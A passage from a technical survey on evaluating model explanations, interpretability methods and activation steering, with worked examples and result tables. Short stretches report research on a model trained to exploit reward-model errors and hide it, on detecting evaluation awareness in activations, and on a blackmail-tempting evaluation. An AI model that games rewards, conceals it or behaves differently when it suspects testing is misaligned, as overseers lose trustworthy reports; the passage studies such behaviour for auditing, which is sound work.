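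Chen and Ji (2019), in *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, used a similar test for explanations made of keywords. Their evaluator is a word list, SentiWordNet, which gives each word a positive, a negative and a neutral score. They add up the scores of the keywords to get the explanation's sentiment. The coherence score is the share of cases that meet either of two conditions:

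- the keywords have a sentiment, and it matches the classifier's prediction; or
- the keywords have no sentiment, and the prediction is wrong.

The second condition treats a lack of sentiment words as an explanation of the mistake. This is questionable because a list of irrelevant words then counts as a success whenever the classifier is wrong.

In the main example, two classifiers correctly label a film review positive. The keywords for one are "a", "moving" and "can", with a positive score of 0. The keywords for the other are "perfect", "comfort" and "truly", with a score of 0.625. "Truly" alone has a score of 0.625, so "perfect" and "comfort" must have added nothing. "Moving" also adds nothing, although it is praise in a film review.

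Such gaps in the word list probably explain why the automatic coherence score was so much lower than the human one. Seven graduate students applied the same two conditions to test reviews, but judged the sentiment of the keywords themselves instead of using the list. On one set of film reviews, the basic classifier's human score was 0.85 and its automatic score was 0.56. After Chen and Ji retrained the classifier to rely more on sentiment words, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63. On a second set, the human score rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and the automatic one from 0.55 to 0.60. The automatic score was about 0.3 too low each time, but it measured the improvement almost correctly because its error was nearly the same before and after retraining. The retraining used the same word list, so it could have raised the automatic score without raising the human one.

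An explanation should at least agree with the decision it explains. One that points to the opposite label is a poor account of the decision, and both tests would catch it. But an explanation can agree with the decision without giving a reason for it, as "this review is negative" does for a negative label.

### Adjusting for leaked labels

Label leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the answer without describing the reason for it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that tries to separate the two. Their observer is T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, which they train to predict the explained model's output. During training they randomly hide either the input or the explanation, so that the observer learns to work with each alone. They then test it on each example three times:

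1. with the input and the explanation;
2. with the input alone;
3. with the explanation alone.

If the observer is right with the explanation alone, the example goes into the leaking group, and otherwise into the non-leaking group. Write aᵢ for the observer's result on example i with both texts and bᵢ for its result with the input alone, each 1 if correct and 0 if not. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is the average gain in each group, averaged over the two groups:

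$$\mathrm{LAS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\in\text{non-leaking}}(a_i-b_i)+\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\in\text{leaking}}(a_i-b_i)\right)$$

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups.

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak the label and raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.95. The other 20, which do not leak it, lower accuracy from 0.60 to 0.50, perhaps because they are confusing. Overall accuracy rises from 0.68 to 0.86, a raw gain of 0.18. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (0.25 − 0.10)/2 = 0.075.

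The adjustment reduces the credit for leaking but does not remove it. If the 80 leaking explanations only restated the label and raised accuracy from 0.70 to 1.00, and the other 20 had no effect, the score would be (0.30 + 0)/2 = 0.15, twice as high as before. Because the two groups count equally whatever their size, one more correct prediction in the group of 20 raises the score by 0.025, four times as much as one in the group of 80. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined.

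The test for leakage is also broader than the definition. An observer can predict from "the soup was cold and the waiter ignored the guests" that the review was negative, so this explanation counts as leaking even though it gives the reasons. Almost any good explanation of a sentiment label will count as leaking for the same reason. With only two labels, an observer that gets no information from an explanation will still be right about half the time, so about half of the irrelevant explanations will count as leaking too.

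Hase and colleagues used multiple-choice commonsense questions and SNLI, the inference dataset from the previous section, both with human-written explanations. The observer could predict the answer from the human explanation alone for about 85% of the commonsense questions and 97% of the SNLI examples. The table gives the observer's accuracy with both texts, and the adjusted score in percentage points, with 95% margins.

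| Source of explanations | Commonsense: accuracy | Commonsense: LAS | SNLI: accuracy | SNLI: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 98.4% | 4.3 ± 2.0 |
| Separate model, one explanation per possible answer | 88.5% | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 99.8% | 6.7 ± 4.5 |
| Same model, after choosing its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 100.0% | 4.3 ± 4.1 |
| Separate model, before an answer is chosen | 82.2% | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 ± 0.9 |
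| Same model, without seeing its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 93.7% | −15.8 ± 1.8 |

On the commonsense questions, the model that chose an answer first and then explained it produced the highest observer accuracy, 92.3%, but its adjusted score was slightly below zero. Most of its advantage came from explanations that leaked the answer. By accuracy alone, it would have ranked above people.

The adjusted scores are not very stable. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other random seeds, the same model scored 0.3 and 6.3 on the commonsense questions instead of −1.3. When they used RoBERTa-Large as the observer instead of T5-Base, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1. A single LAS score is therefore specific to the observer used to compute it.

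Three of the researchers also took the observer's role on 600 examples. In 78% of cases, they agreed with T5-Base on whether an explanation leaked. They agreed on its effect (helpful, harmful or neither) in only 58.5%, compared with about 49% expected by chance. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5-Base, only 50 helped the human experts, often because the experts could already predict the answer from the input. The rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.29, which is statistically significant but too low to trust the score for an individual explanation.

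Hase and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they supported the answer. The ratings correlated poorly with the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone, even though the researchers told workers to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. This may be because good explanations usually leak the answer, or because people like explanations that sound decisive. Either way, a researcher who chose an LLM judge because it agreed with such ratings could end up with one that rewards leakage.

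### Removing the explanation before the test

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) avoids leakage by withholding explanations during the test. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples of the teacher's decisions, some with explanations, and then has to predict the teacher's decisions on new texts. An explanation that only encodes the decision doesn't help the student, because the student already sees the decision during training and has no explanation to decode during the test.

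Write f_T for the teacher's label and f_S for the student's. The simulation accuracy on N new texts is

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f_S(x_i)=f_T(x_i)]$$

and the value of the explanations is A for a student trained with them minus A for a student trained without them.

The teacher in the sentiment experiment was a BERT classifier with 93.5% accuracy on IMDb film reviews. The explanations were highlighted words, always the 10% that a method ranked as most important. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven methods, including:

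- **LIME**, which removes words from the text at random and fits a simple linear model to the teacher's responses;
- **integrated gradients**, which measures how sensitive the teacher's output is to each word as the input changes gradually from a neutral starting point to the real text;
- **attention**, which takes the weights the teacher itself assigns to words.

Students used the highlights in one of two ways. Attention regularisation trains the student to direct its attention towards the highlighted words, while multitask learning trains it to predict the highlights as well as the label. The table gives simulation accuracy for three kinds of student. The "position code" is a deliberately useless explanation that highlights the first 10% of words if the decision was positive and the next 10% if it was negative.

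| Highlighted words | BERT-base, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | Recurrent network with attention, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | Recurrent network without attention, multitask, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 78.2% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| Position code | 82.8% | 68.0% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
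| Attention | 93.9% | 81.1% | 78.1% |

For the first two students, the position code lowered accuracy, as it should. An observer that saw the code during the test would have scored 100%. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that their test resists this kind of cheating, but for the student in the last column, the position code raised accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as attention did, and random words raised it by 4.7. Having any second task to learn apparently helped this student when it had 4,000 reviews. With 8,000, the gain was 0.6 points for the position code and 3.2 for attention. Random highlighting is therefore a better baseline than no highlighting. Compared with random highlighting, attention's gain with 4,000 reviews was 2.3 points instead of 7.0.

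The test also worked on explanations known to be good. In an experiment with 600 film reviews, people acted as the teacher by highlighting words as reasons for the label. Their highlights raised a BERT student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. When Pruthi and colleagues removed highlights at random, accuracy tended to fall as they removed more, with a correlation of −0.72.

Human students learned much less. Thirty crowdworkers in three groups each saw 40 reviews with the teacher's predictions and highlighted words, then guessed the teacher's predictions on 20 more. They were right 68% of the time after seeing words chosen by LIME, 69% after words chosen by attention and 75% after random words. The differences were not statistically significant. The study was too small to show that the highlights were useless to people, but it does not support using the BERT students' results as a substitute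 for human results.

A student-teacher test scores a method of explanation across many examples, so it can't show whether the explanation of one particular review is good. The student also needs a way to learn from the explanations. This is simple for highlighted words but harder for free text, which Pruthi and colleagues did not test.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Two later scores keep the explanation in the test but are meant to subtract the part that only repeats the answer. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each explanation with an empty one that combines the question and the answer into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

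They train two observers, both T5-Large. One predicts the answer y from the empty explanation b, and the other from b together with the real explanation r. The score for one explanation is

$$\mathrm{REV}=\log\frac{p(y\mid r,b)}{p(y\mid b)}$$

If the first observer gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9, REV is log(1.8) ≈ 0.59. An explanation that adds nothing to the statement scores about 0, and one that points to another answer scores below 0. REV also rises when an explanation makes an already correct observer more confident, which would not change accuracy.

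The data were three sets of questions and a version of SNLI with explanations. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, human explanations had an average REV score of 0.79, and those from three versions of a T5 model scored 0.78, 0.58 and 0.56. Crowdworkers who rated 230 examples ranked the four sources in the same order. LAS and a plain accuracy gain reversed the last two, so REV matched the crowdworkers better only on the order of that pair, whose REV scores differed by just 0.02.

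REV can be high when the explained model is wrong. GPT-3 answered 77% of one set of commonsense questions correctly, and its explanations had an average REV of 0.92. LaMDA, a Google model, answered only 59% correctly, but its explanations averaged 0.99. Both models gave informative support for whatever answer they had chosen, so a high REV is no evidence that the answer is right. This is not necessarily a fault in a test of explanations, since a wrong decision also has a reason.

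When there are only a few fixed labels, the empty explanation gives away the answer and leaves almost nothing for the real explanation to add. An observer given "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" can infer that the answer to the original yes-or-no question was yes. For sentiment, the empty explanation would be something like "The review about cold soup is negative". If the real explanation raised the observer's probability for "negative" from 0.98 to 0.99, REV would be only 0.01, however good that explanation was.

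Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, instead train the observer to ignore leaked labels. Their method has three steps.

1. A small, simple classifier learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words it depends on most are treated as leaks, because such a model can learn shortcuts but not reasoning.
2. A T5-Base model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, while the correct answer stays the same. "The answer is True" also appears as "The answer is False", for example.
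3. A second T5-Base model, the observer, learns from all the versions together, with a penalty if it relies on patterns that hold in one version but not in another.

Since "True" and "False" now appear equally often with the same correct answer, the observer gains nothing by reading them. The score compares this observer with a third T5-Base model that sees only the question x:

$$\mathrm{RORA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\log p(y_i\mid x_i,r_i)-\log p(y_i\mid x_i)\bigr)$$

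Jiang and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The human explanations are lists of relevant facts, such as "Horses are bigger than people". The table compares them with explanations that leak the answer.

| Explanation | RORA | RORA without the leakage steps | REV | Plain accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.138 |
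| Facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.406 |
| Question and answer as a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.376 |
| Answer only | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.406 |

A good score should be about the same for the first two rows and lower for the others. Only the full RORA method does this. Without the leakage steps, "the answer is True" scores 0.673, close to log 2 ≈ 0.693, which is the most any explanation can add when the observer starts from an even guess. LAS is undefined for the second and fourth rows because every explanation in them leaks.

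Crowdworkers judged explanations by four language models for 229 questions, rating whether each explanation supported the answer and how much new information it gave. RORA ranked the models in the same order as the crowdworkers did, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last. The plain accuracy gain and the version of RORA without the leakage steps also produced this order, so the ranking is not evidence that the correction for leakage works. For individual explanations, RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the human judgments, compared with 0.05 for REV. The square of RORA's correlation is 0.13, which is below Arawjo's minimum of 0.2.

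RORA may also be a bad fit for sentiment. A simple classifier that reads explanations of negative reviews will learn that "cold", "rude" and "disappointing" predict the label. The first step would mark those words as leaks, and the second would rewrite "the soup was cold" as something like "the soup was delicious". The observer would learn to ignore the words that give the reason. Jiang and colleagues describe the answer and the reason as deeply entangled even in the questions they tested, where the explanations consist of facts and the two are easier to separate.

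### From a correct prediction to the real reason

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces people. Hase and colleagues point out that the older practice of comparing generated explanations with human ones, usually by counting shared word sequences, rewards plausibility. If the correct answer is A and the model chose B, an explanation that supports A will look more like the human one, even though it can't be why the model chose B.

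The choice of target label affects what the score measures. LAS and the student-teacher test ask the observer to predict what the explained model did. In the StrategyQA experiment, the language models received each question with its correct answer and wrote an explanation for that answer. The observer then tried to predict the correct answer. RORA therefore measured how well the explanations supported correct answers, and even a perfect score would not have shown why GPT-4 answers as it does.

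Even when the target is the model's own decision, explanations can make that decision predictable and still give the wrong reason for it. For example, a sentiment classifier might learn to label any text with the word "film" positive and every other text negative. The test set has 50 film reviews that praise the acting and 50 restaurant reviews that complain about the service. A second model explains each decision by mentioning the acting or the service. An observer who reads these explanations can predict all 100 decisions, yet every explanation is wrong about the reason. Adjusting for leakage would not reveal this, because the explanations contain relevant information beyond the label, even though the classifier did not use that information.

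Different test cases would reveal it. If a researcher rewrote the 50 film reviews so that they criticised the acting, the observer would predict "negative" each time and the classifier would still answer "positive". *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses the term counterfactual simulatability for this kind of test, in which the observer uses an explanation of one decision to predict the model's decisions on altered inputs. The self-consistency checks in the previous section also ran the model on an altered text, but that text was itself the explanation. In a simulatability test, the observer has to be able to use the explanation to predict the model's decisions on texts that the explanation's writer did not choose.

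The result depends on which alterations the researcher tries. Changing the actors' names would change neither the observer's prediction nor the classifier's label, so the false explanation would pass. Only alterations that separate the stated reason from other possible reasons count as evidence, and the researcher has to think of the word "film" as a possible reason before testing it. The result also depends on how the observer reads the explanation. Two observers given "The acting was praised" could make different predictions about a review that praised the acting but called the plot terrible.

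In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, two reasonable tests gave very different results for LIME. Besides training students, they removed the highlighted words from the review and measured how much the teacher's output changed. Removing LIME's words had the largest effect, 0.32, compared with 0.28 for attention, 0.17 for integrated gradients and 0.04 for random words. But LIME's words barely helped the BERT-base student. LIME's lead is partly built in, because it chooses words by removing parts of the text and watching the output. Removal also produces broken sentences unlike anything in the teacher's training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. Still, words can strongly affect one decision without helping a student much in predicting others.

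A faithful explanation can also be unhelpful. Pruthi and colleagues note that if a teacher model's explanation consisted of all its weights, a student model with the same architecture could predict every decision perfectly, but no person could use the explanation. They therefore limited explanations to highlighted words and used several kinds of student model.

A more capable observer creates a different difficulty. If it can judge a review's sentiment itself, and the teacher is usually right, explanations can hardly improve its predictions of the teacher's output. The BERT-base student in the table matched the teacher on 91.5% of reviews without explanations. A current language model would probably start higher still, and a gain close to zero would then reveal little about the explanations. In their study with crowdworkers, Pruthi and colleagues dealt with this by choosing reviews so that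 the teacher was wrong on half of them. An observer who judges only the sentiment then predicts the teacher's output correctly just half the time, and has to learn something about the teacher to do better.

Testing directly whether any of these scores tracks faithfulness requires cases where the real reason is known. A researcher can create them by training a classifier on data in which a chosen word, such as "film", determines the label, and confirming on altered texts that the classifier relies on that word. The researcher can then compare the scores of explanations that name the word with those of explanations that give a more sensible-sounding reason. The human checks on LAS, REV and RORA instead asked people to predict an answer or to rate how well an explanation supported one, and a plausible but false explanation can do well on both.

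## Tests on a model's internal activity

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that a language model computes internally as it processes a text. A researcher can have a language model describe an activation by showing it texts that produce a high value, or by training it to take the activation itself as input.

Such descriptions could help catch explanations that predict a decision but give the wrong reason for it. If the sentiment classifier in the previous section labels a text positive because of the word "film", a good description of its activations should mention films. But researchers can't look up the correct description of an activation, so they mostly score descriptions with another model.

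### Scoring a description of a neuron

A neuron is a single unit of the model, with one activation for each word, or piece of a word, in a text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring for neurons in 2023. GPT-4 first reads texts with the neuron's activations and writes a short description, such as "words about temperature". A simulator, also a language model, then predicts the activation for each word of a text from only the text and the description. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. This is a form of simulatability in which the observer predicts an internal number instead of the model's answer.

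In the invented example below, the neuron responds to words about temperature.

| | The | waiter | brought | cold | soup | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | |
| Predicted from "words about temperature" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "restaurant complaints" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0.84 |

The second description is wrong but still scores 0.84, because "cold" is the main complaint in this sentence. The two descriptions would score differently on a weather report, so the score depends on which texts the researcher includes. It also depends on the simulator, just as LAS depends on its observer.

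In 2024, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed two tests that require less computation because the judge gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a number for every word. They applied the tests to the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In detection, a judge reads the description and a mixture of texts, and picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether those words activate the feature. The description "restaurant complaints" can score well in detection because it identifies the right texts, while fuzzing can show that the feature responds to "cold" and not to "waiter".

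The results of both tests depend on the share of texts that activate the feature. Suppose a judge picks out 90% of the activating texts and 5% of the others. If half the texts activate the feature, 95% of its picks are correct. If only 1% do, as is more typical of ordinary text, 15% are correct. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, reports a similar drop when an LLM judge decided whether a text contained a given concept. Across the four settings tested, the judge's F1 score was between 0.85 and 0.89 when half the texts contained the concept, and between 0.44 and 0.50 when about 1% did.

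Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the OpenAI descriptions by checking whether a neuron was active on all the texts that mention the described concept and on no others, and whether changing its activation changed the model's behaviour as the description implies. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. A high simulation score is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the neuron for the concept in its description.

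*AXBENCH* also tests feature descriptions, including ones that did not score highly. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from automatically written feature descriptions and had GPT-4o-mini write texts containing each concept. The feature with the matching description gave a text with the concept a higher score than a text without it in about 70% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the figure was 92%. For many concepts, then, the autoencoder had a suitable feature, but the description was attached to a different one. Wu and colleagues note that these descriptions tend to be about particular words and to miss broader ideas.

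### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describe a model's activations in text without needing a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation, which is a long list of numbers, from the model under study and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor has its later layers removed.

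Write h for an activation, ĥ for its reconstruction and h̄ for the average activation. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average. During training, the verbalizer gets a higher reward for closer reconstructions, and the reconstructor learns to reduce its error on the verbalizer's texts.

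A plain copy of a language model writes nonsense about an activation because it has never received one as input, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with ordinary supervised training. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read a text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where the text breaks off. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The final explanations keep the summaries' style of short paragraphs, so they sound plausible partly because they began as imitations of another model's guesses.

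The researchers tested whether the explanations are informative in five settings where they could tell in advance what an activation was likely to contain, such as a user's occupation that was clear from the context. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tests are therefore useful for comparing autoencoders, but they do not show that anyone needs an autoencoder to get this information.

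### The judges in the autoencoder study

FVE needs no judge, but several of the other results depend on one.

| Result | Judge | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about the text | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Described as generally reliable, with some errors |
| Explanations showing that the model suspects a test | A prompted model | 97% agreement on 186 explanations |
| Success in finding a model's hidden motive | Claude Opus 4.6 | Rubric adjusted until it matched human grades on 22 reports |

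The second result concerns evaluation awareness, where a model suspects that it is being tested. To measure it without relying on what the model writes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from 50 random points in each response. They counted the response as aware if the judge flagged at least one of the 50 explanations. Under this rule, if the judge wrongly and independently flagged 1% of explanations, 39% of responses would count as aware even if none were. A sample of 186 explanations is too small to rule out a 1% false-positive rate.

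The control transcripts provide better evidence. The classifier flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. A count that low would require a false-positive rate below about 1 in 1,000 explanations. The flagging rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate also moved in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or altered the activations to make the model more or less suspicious.

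The judge's errors could still differ between evaluations and coding sessions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it hard to make the judge distinguish explanations that mention a test from those that only describe a task's format, and exam questions are more likely than coding sessions to produce explanations that only describe the format. The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the rate was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly voiced suspicion, so the method missed some cases.

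The third result comes from an auditing exercise. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in reward models and to hide this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated that model and wrote a report, and Opus 4.6 judged whether the report identified the root cause. With the autoencoder, Sonnet could find the root cause without access to the training data.

The researchers checked the judge on the same 22 reports that they had used to adjust its rubric, so the match is not an independent estimate of its accuracy. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned about the reward-model errors in training, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights instead of from the activation. An auditor looking for leads can use the information either way, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence about what the model was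 computing at that moment.

### False statements in the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. For example, the explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject.

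Two other signs helped separate true claims from false ones. A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations of activations at nearby words. On average, deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking a single claim. The researchers advise readers to look for repeated themes and distrust individual details.

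All this evidence is about claims that a judge can check against the text. An explanation may also include claims that the judge can't check this way, such as that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a trick. The error rate for these claims could be higher or lower.

### Whether good reconstruction gives the words their usual meaning

The training objective does not require the words to mean what a reader takes them to mean. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some explanations became garbled while FVE kept rising, because the two models had developed a code that was useless to a reader.

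The researchers looked for a hidden code in the final versions by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French, and then running the reconstructor again. FVE dropped only a little, so the information is not stored in exact wording, word order or punctuation. But these tests would miss a code that uses ordinary words with the wrong meanings.

Suppose topic accounts for 70% of the variance in a model's activations on reviews, sentiment for 5%, and everything else for 25%. An autoencoder that conveys topic and sentiment perfectly, and nothing else, has an FVE of 0.75. Leaving out sentiment would lower its FVE by only 0.05. If the verbalizer always swapped "positive" and "negative", the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and FVE would still be 0.75. Translating the explanations into French would not reveal the problem, because the translation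 would preserve the swap.

A complete reversal is unlikely, because the supervised stage starts both models with the usual meanings, and the five tests with known information would detect large departures from them. A partial reversal is a more realistic danger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did. Naming the wrong Korean king may still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation, in which case training would do little to remove the error. FVE is also a poor guide for comparing models. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE than the two for Haiku models, but did best on four of the five tests.

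Editing an explanation and observing what the model does provides more direct evidence. In one experiment, the researchers told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers would be rewarded, and then a user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation that mentioned the reward, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the activations made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random change did. The edit did not contain the words "odd" or "even", so it could not have worked just by promoting a word in the answer.

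The experiment shows that the reconstructor links "penalty" to a change with the expected effect. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was accurate, because the reconstructor might produce a similar difference from a sentence a researcher made up. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In another experiment, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

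### Evaluating steered text

Adding a chosen change to a model's activations in order to alter its output is called steering. A common method uses pairs of texts that differ in one property, such as a positive and a negative sentence about the same subject. If a(x⁺) and a(x⁻) are the model's activations for the two texts in a pair, the steering vector is the average difference over n pairs:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a(x_i^{+})-a(x_i^{-})\bigr)$$

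While the model writes, the researcher adds the vector s, multiplied by a strength λ, to its activations. The researcher uses a positive λ to increase the property and a negative λ to reduce it.

Many early studies tested steering on multiple-choice questions, where success is easy to count. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, showed that success on these questions may not carry over to free text. They steered Llama 2 to accept changes to its own programming, and it accepted a more formal tone when it had to choose between two answers but not when it could reply freely.

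Pres and colleagues also warn against judging one sampled reply. After they steered the model towards short-term rewards, it generated a reply that favoured waiting a year for a better car. But where the reply gave the preference, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could easily have favoured the immediate option. They therefore recommend measuring probabilities as well as reading the output, and comparing both with those of the unsteered model.

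Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering on summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 models. They scored each property with at least two evaluators:

| Property | Evaluators |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, from −1 to 1 | VADER, a rule-based word list; a fine-tuned BERT classifier |
| Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | Toxic-BERT, with separate scores for toxic and severely toxic text; a RoBERTa classifier |
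| Fluency and repetition | Perplexity; Distinct-2, the share of two-word (or two-character) sequences that are different from each other |
| Similarity to a reference summary | ROUGE, which counts shared words and sequences; BERTScore, which compares word vectors |

The next table gives average sentiment scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, which has about a billion parameters. The model was prompted to emphasise either the negative or the positive side of the article.

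| Method | VADER | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, λ = −2 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Steering, λ = −1 | −0.29 | −0.32 |
| Negative prompt | −0.42 | −0.18 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Positive prompt | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Steering, λ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Steering, λ = 2 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Strong steering changes sentiment more than a prompt does, according to both evaluators. Milder steering in the negative direction changes sentiment less than the prompt when scored by VADER, but more when scored by the classifier. Averaging the two evaluators' scores gives −0.30 for both methods, which hides this difference.

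The toxicity evaluators' scores differ even more. At λ = 2, the average score was 0.27 for Toxic-BERT's "toxic" label, 0.04 for RoBERTa and 0.00 for "severely toxic". Researchers who used only RoBERTa would report almost no effect, despite the clear effect on Toxic-BERT's "toxic" label. Human labels for a sample of these summaries would help show which evaluator is right.

### The trade-off between control and quality

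Strong steering also damages the text. To check their quality measures, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, the faithfulness to the source and the fluency of 250 summaries at each steering strength.

| λ | Faithfulness (LLM judge) | BERTScore | Fluency (LLM judge) | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
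| 0 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Quality is nearly unchanged at λ = 1 and drops sharply by λ = 2. The paper does not name the model or the steered property behind these figures, so readers cannot match them with the sentiment scores above, where λ = 2 had by far the largest effect. The same general pattern holds across the study. Larger models could be steered more strongly before quality dropped, and toxicity steering reduced quality the most.

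The automatic measures follow the judge's ratings closely across strengths. But this agreement is between averages, so it does not show that BERTScore can identify the unfaithful summaries at a given strength. The check also compares two sets of automatic scores, without human ratings, and covers readability but not sentiment or toxicity.

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage. In the first, the model invents facts that fit the steered property. One article reported criticism of the airline Finnair over its statements about flights in Ukrainian airspace, and the unsteered summary included this criticism. With positive steering at λ = 1.5, the summary began with the claim that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers", which a sentiment evaluator would count as a success.

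At higher steering strengths, the text breaks down into repetition. With toxicity steering at λ = 5, one summary was a single swear word repeated over and over. A toxicity classifier can score this output highly even though it is no longer a summary. Evaluators can also become unreliable on such text. In the readability experiments, the two regression models produced conflicting scores once the steering was strong enough to damage the writing.

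Combining a prompt with mild steering was the best compromise. For a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the combination moved average sentiment to about ±0.5 with λ = ±0.5. Steering alone needed a λ of about ±1.5, where quality starts to suffer.

### How AxBench combines three scores

*AXBENCH* puts control and quality into one number. The model answers an ordinary instruction while the researcher steers it towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An LLM judge then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three questions: how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I), and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

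$$\text{overall}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

and it is 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency gets 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If it ignores the instruction completely, it gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. The geometric mean in the first section has the same effect.

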